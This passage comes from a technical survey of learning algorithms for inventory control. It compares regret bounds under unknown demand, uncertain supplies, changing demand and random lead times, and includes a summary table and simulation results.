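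Under a mild condition on demand, the long-run cost is a convex function of the order-up-to level, so the algorithm can narrow down the best level by comparing a few. Leaving out logarithms and the scale of costs and stock levels, its regret over $T$ days is of order

$$L\sqrt T+D,$$

where $D$ is the expected number of days until customers have asked for one unit. The second term arises because a store that has ordered too much must wait for the excess to sell before it can try a lower level. An earlier bound grew exponentially with the lead time. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) also obtains regret of order $L\sqrt T$ with a more general method.

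Sometimes the supplier delivers less than the store ordered. *Learning to Order for Inventory Systems with Lost Sales and Uncertain Supplies* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) treats both demand and the delivered quantity as unknown, again with a fixed lead time. The benchmark is the best policy that orders the same amount every day. Data collected with a large daily order also show how smaller ones would have performed, so the algorithm can discard poor quantities without trying each one. Its regret against the benchmark is of order $L+\sqrt T$. With long lead times, the same bound holds against the best possible policy, because constant orders are then nearly optimal.

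A constant order works badly for a store with a hard constraint. The store would have to order 10 units every day, because any smaller order would eventually violate the constraint if demand stayed at 10. Mean demand is 4, so the stock would grow by an average of 6 units a day without limit.

Demand can also change over time. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) divides the $T$ days into $k$ periods with different demand distributions. The store doesn't know when the changes happen, while the benchmark uses the best level for each period. If customers wait for missing units, the store eventually observes all demand, and the regret is of order $(L+1)\sqrt{kT}$ even if the store doesn't know $k$. If customers leave instead and the lead time is positive, the bound is weaker, as the table shows.

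| Source | Unknown | Lead time | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Jia | demand | fixed and known | best order-up-to level | $L\sqrt T+D$ |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | demand and delivered quantity | fixed | best constant order | $L+\sqrt T$ |
| Amiri and colleagues, lost sales | changing demand | fixed | best order-up-to level in each period | $(L+1)^{2/3}k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ if $k$ is known |

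Halving the average daily loss takes 4 times as many days with regret of order $\sqrt T$, and 8 times as many with $T^{2/3}$. The rates differ because the store can use data from one level to work out the cost of every other level if customers wait, but only the cost of lower levels if they leave. With a lead time, even that works only while the store never lowers its level. Amiri and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

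None of these bounds limits the number of stock-outs, because all three models treat a missing unit as a cost. In the first two models, the store opens with nothing on the shelf and nothing on order, so it has to turn away every customer until its first delivery arrives $L$ days later.

### Unknown and random lead times

There are fewer results for lead times that are both random and unknown. Chen, Lyu and colleagues describe the first learning algorithm with a proven regret bound for this case in *Learning in Lost-Sales Inventory Systems with Stochastic Lead Times and Random Supplies*. The store starts with no information about demand, lead times or delivered quantities, and the benchmark is again the best constant order. The lead time is a fixed part plus a random part with an upper limit. The fixed part only adds a term to the regret, but the part of the regret that grows with time is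 multiplied by a polynomial in that limit.

Temizöz and colleagues offer simulations instead of a regret guarantee. They train a neural network on many simulated stores and give it the current estimates of demand and lead times as inputs, so it needs no retraining when the estimates change. They estimate the lead-time distribution from observed frequencies. With both distributions unknown, the network's average profit over 200 days was 2.0% below that of the same network with the true distributions. Over 2,000 days the gap was 0.3%. When later orders could arrive before earlier ones, the gaps were 3.0% and 0.6%. The network can still run out of stock, and its designers have to specify the plausible ranges of demand and lead times before training.

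Overtaking also affects which rule is cheapest. *Exploiting random lead times for significant inventory cost savings* (2018) cites a simple example in which a store cuts its inventory cost by more than 40% by basing its orders on the inventory level instead of keeping a constant order-up-to level. A store that must never run out can't save money by letting its position fall this way, because its next orders may all take four days even if recent ones arrived early. It needs a position of at least 50 every morning.
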